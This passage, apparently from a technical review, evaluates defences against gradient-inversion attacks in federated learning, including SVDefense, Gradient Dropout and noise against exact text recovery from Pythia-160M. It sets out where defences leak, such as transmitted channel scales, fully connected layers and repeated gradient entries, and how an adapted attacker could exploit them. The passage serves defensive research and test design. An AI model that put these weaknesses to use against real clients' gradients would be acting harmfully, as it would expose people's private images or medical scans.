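The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strong each pattern is. The client keeps the strongest patterns until their squared singular values make up a share $T$ of the total, and deletes the others. It sets

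$$T = 1 - e^{-\beta H}, \qquad \beta = 0.3,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the squared singular values, a measure of how evenly they are spread. In one layer the entropy ranged from about 2 to 4.5, which gives shares of 45% to 74%. It was lowest for clients with a very uneven mix of classes. Those clients were also easier to attack, so the rule deletes more from their gradients. The client scales each channel by the length of its gradient before the decomposition, so that channels with large gradients lose less.

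The SVDefense paper tests its defence against an informed attacker by training an inversion network in the same way as Wu and colleagues. The mean squared errors on CIFAR-10 are below, and higher values mean better protection. pFGD is a defence that deletes some of the gradient's frequency components.

| Defence | Cosine attack | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.055 | 0.029 |
| Outpost | 0.018 | 0.022 |
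| pFGD | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| SVDefense | 0.062 | 0.047 |

Against the cosine attack, pFGD kept the reconstruction error about as high as guessing the average colour would, but the trained attack cut that error by two-thirds. Gaussian noise also protected less against the trained attack, even though the noise was stronger in that test (0.1, compared with 0.03 for the cosine attack). SVDefense protected best against the trained attack, with an error only about a quarter below that of the guess. Luo and colleagues call this attacker impractical, because someone who already has similar data has little reason to steal more. Their argument is unconvincing for medical records, where public scans exist but a particular patient's scan is still private.

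The trained attacker didn't use everything that clients send under SVDefense. Besides the truncated patterns, each client uploads the channel scales, which are the exact lengths of the original gradient in every channel. For a ResNet-18, the server receives about 4,800 of these lengths, one per convolutional channel, which is more than the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The lengths may not be enough to determine the image, but an attacker with a list of suspected images could use them to check each one.

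SVDefense also leaves some layers' gradients unchanged. For a single image, a fully connected layer's gradient is one column times one row, so it contains only one pattern, and the client always keeps at least one. If the network's first layer is fully connected, an attacker can still recover the exact image by dividing that layer's gradient by its bias gradient. This follows from the published formulas and doesn't contradict the test results, which came from convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

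### Accuracy and time on small devices

In a test on spoken commands, SVDefense reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 78.0% without a defence and 53.5% with Gaussian noise. It can beat the undefended model because Luo and colleagues also made the server give more weight to clients with balanced data.

Luo and colleagues timed the defences on a Raspberry Pi 4, which trains on its main processor, and on two small Nvidia computers with graphics hardware, the Jetson Orin Nano and TX2. Without a defence, one pass over a client's CIFAR-10 data took 130 seconds on the Pi, 3.6 on the Orin Nano and 4.5 on the TX2. Training on the Pi is so slow that none of the tested defences added much to the total time. On the Nvidia devices, uniform noise made training take two to three times as long, because drawing millions of random numbers is slow on such hardware. Pruning, which requires sorting the gradient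 entries, was notably slow on the Orin Nano. They left Soteria out because it needs too much computation for these devices.

SVDefense added little time in most tests because the client applies it once per round. The exception was handwritten letters, where training took about a second and the decomposition took about as long. Sending fewer patterns reduced communication time by 24% to 49%.

### Gradient Dropout: putting the noise in random places

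Every targeted defence gives an attacker a rule to study. Gradient Dropout, the defence that Sotthiwat and colleagues propose, chooses the places at random at every step:

$$\tilde g_j = \begin{cases} g_j / p & \text{with probability } p \\ \text{a draw from } \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $p$ keeps the gradient correct on average. With $p = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.005$, the client replaces 40% of the entries with noise. On CIFAR-10, the model reached about 88% accuracy, compared with 89% without a defence. The SSIM of reconstructions stayed below 0.2.

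The comparison with uniform noise is hard to explain. Uniform noise with the same $\sigma$ reduced accuracy to about 72%, whereas Gradient Dropout with $p = 0.1$ lost only about three points. Here, 90% of the entries are pure noise and the client multiplies the others by ten, so the total error should be at least about as large as with uniform noise. Something other than the amount of noise probably differed between the runs. Ren and Zhang later found an advantage of about three points over uniform noise of similar strength.

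Sotthiwat and colleagues prove that the true image's gradient stays some distance from the altered gradient, so the true image can't match perfectly. However, an attacker only needs the true image to match better than other images do.

The team also tested two attacks built to handle defences, Learning to Invert and Mjölnir, a diffusion attack that denoises the gradient first. Both roughly recovered the objects in images protected by uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.008. With Gradient Dropout, Learning to Invert recovered only coarse colours and Mjölnir failed. These results are for a small LeNet and are shown as pictures without scores. The team doesn't compare the two defences at equal accuracy.

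Adding noise at unpredictable positions doesn't protect a gradient that repeats the same information many times. In the hundred-neuron example, the attacker can divide each entry by that neuron's known output error and multiply by 0.6. About 60 neurons then give exactly the same pixel value and the other 40 give scattered ones, so the attacker can tell which value is right without knowing in advance where the noise is. Adding noise to every neuron, with more on the strong one, left an uncertainty of 0.34. In a real network the attacker doesn't know the output errors, but about 6.7 million of a ResNet-18's 11.2 million gradient entries would still be exact apart from the known scaling.

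Strong noise can also be easy to detect. If the true entries are typically 0.0005 and the noise is 0.005, discarding every entry above 0.0025 in magnitude would remove about 62% of the noisy entries and almost none of the true ones. Neither trained attack was designed to look for agreement among entries or to discard outliers, so their failure is only weak evidence that placing noise at random is safer than placing it by sensitivity.

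### Noise that stopped exact text recovery

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of plain noise succeeding as a defence. The attacker is a client that sees only the change in the shared model and subtracts its own contribution to get the average gradient of the other clients.

In the main test, four clients each trained the language model Pythia-160M on 32 short passages from film reviews. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 passages exactly and produced no false ones. It collects the words that appear in the gradient, proposes passages made from them, and accepts a passage only if its gradient fits the observed one. It then subtracts the gradients of accepted passages to make the rest easier to find, which raised the total from 51 to 100.

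Gaussian noise reduced exact recovery from 100 to zero at every level Shrikanth and colleagues tested. Clipping made no difference, because it only rescales the gradient and the attack estimates each sentence's scale anyway.

Several parts of this attack depend on precise gradient values. In Pythia, as in the word-count model, only words that a client used have non-zero rows in the input part of the gradient. The test data contained 921 distinct words and word pieces, and the attack found 866 of them. Any noise makes all of the roughly 50,000 rows non-zero, so the attacker can no longer identify the client's words by looking for non-zero rows. The acceptance test also requires the gradients of at least three words in a sentence to match at nearly the same scale. If no sentence passes, the attacker has nothing to subtract and the attack stops.

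The score is also strict, because one wrong word makes a sentence count as a failure, whereas a photograph with every pixel slightly wrong is still recognisable. In their own text experiments, Wu and colleagues recovered 82% of the words and word pieces in 16-piece passages, despite noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If errors were independent, only about 5% of such passages would be entirely correct, although a reader could learn a great deal from the others. That attack was easier because each gradient came from one passage instead of 128.

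Shrikanth and colleagues don't describe adapting their attack to the noise. An adapted version could rank words by the size of their rows instead of looking for zeros, and accept looser matches. FedAdam, a different way of updating the shared model, also reduced recovery to zero, but they caution that this shows only that the current attack fails, since another might take FedAdam into account. The same caution applies to the noise result, although averaging over many sentences makes an adapted attack harder.

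### Requirements for a fair test

A test of targeted noise should give the attacker the selection rule and everything the client sends, including scales and noise levels, because this information can reverse the ranking of two defences. Luo and colleagues compared noise on the largest 20% of gradient entries with noise of the same strength on the smallest 80%. Against the ordinary cosine attack, noise on the small entries gave slightly higher accuracy and slightly better protection. But it leaves the largest entries exact, and Fan and colleagues' attack worked about as well with only the largest 20% as with the whole gradient, so an attacker who knew the rule could ignore the noisy 80%.

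The defended models also need to be equally accurate. If one reaches 80% accuracy and another 54%, testers can't tell which defence protects better for the same loss of accuracy. They should adjust each defence until the accuracies match, using the same training procedure throughout. The comparison should include uniform noise and noise on randomly chosen components, to separate the effect of where noise is placed from the effect of adding less of it.

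A defence's protection can change during training, as CENSOR's did, but Luo and colleagues ran most of their comparisons in the first round. Testers need to attack the first round, the middle of training and the final model, and retrain any inversion network each time.

For worst-case results, testers should score each image by its best reconstruction from any attack or starting point. The number of images also matters, because finding no recognisable reconstruction among ten images is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level. That limit falls to 2.3% with 128 images and 0.3% with 1,000.

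A network trained on many chest X-rays can generate a plausible one without using the client's gradient, so trained attacks need a further check. Testers can give the network a gradient from a different patient and score the result against the original image. Only the improvement over that score when the network receives the client's own gradient measures what that gradient revealed.
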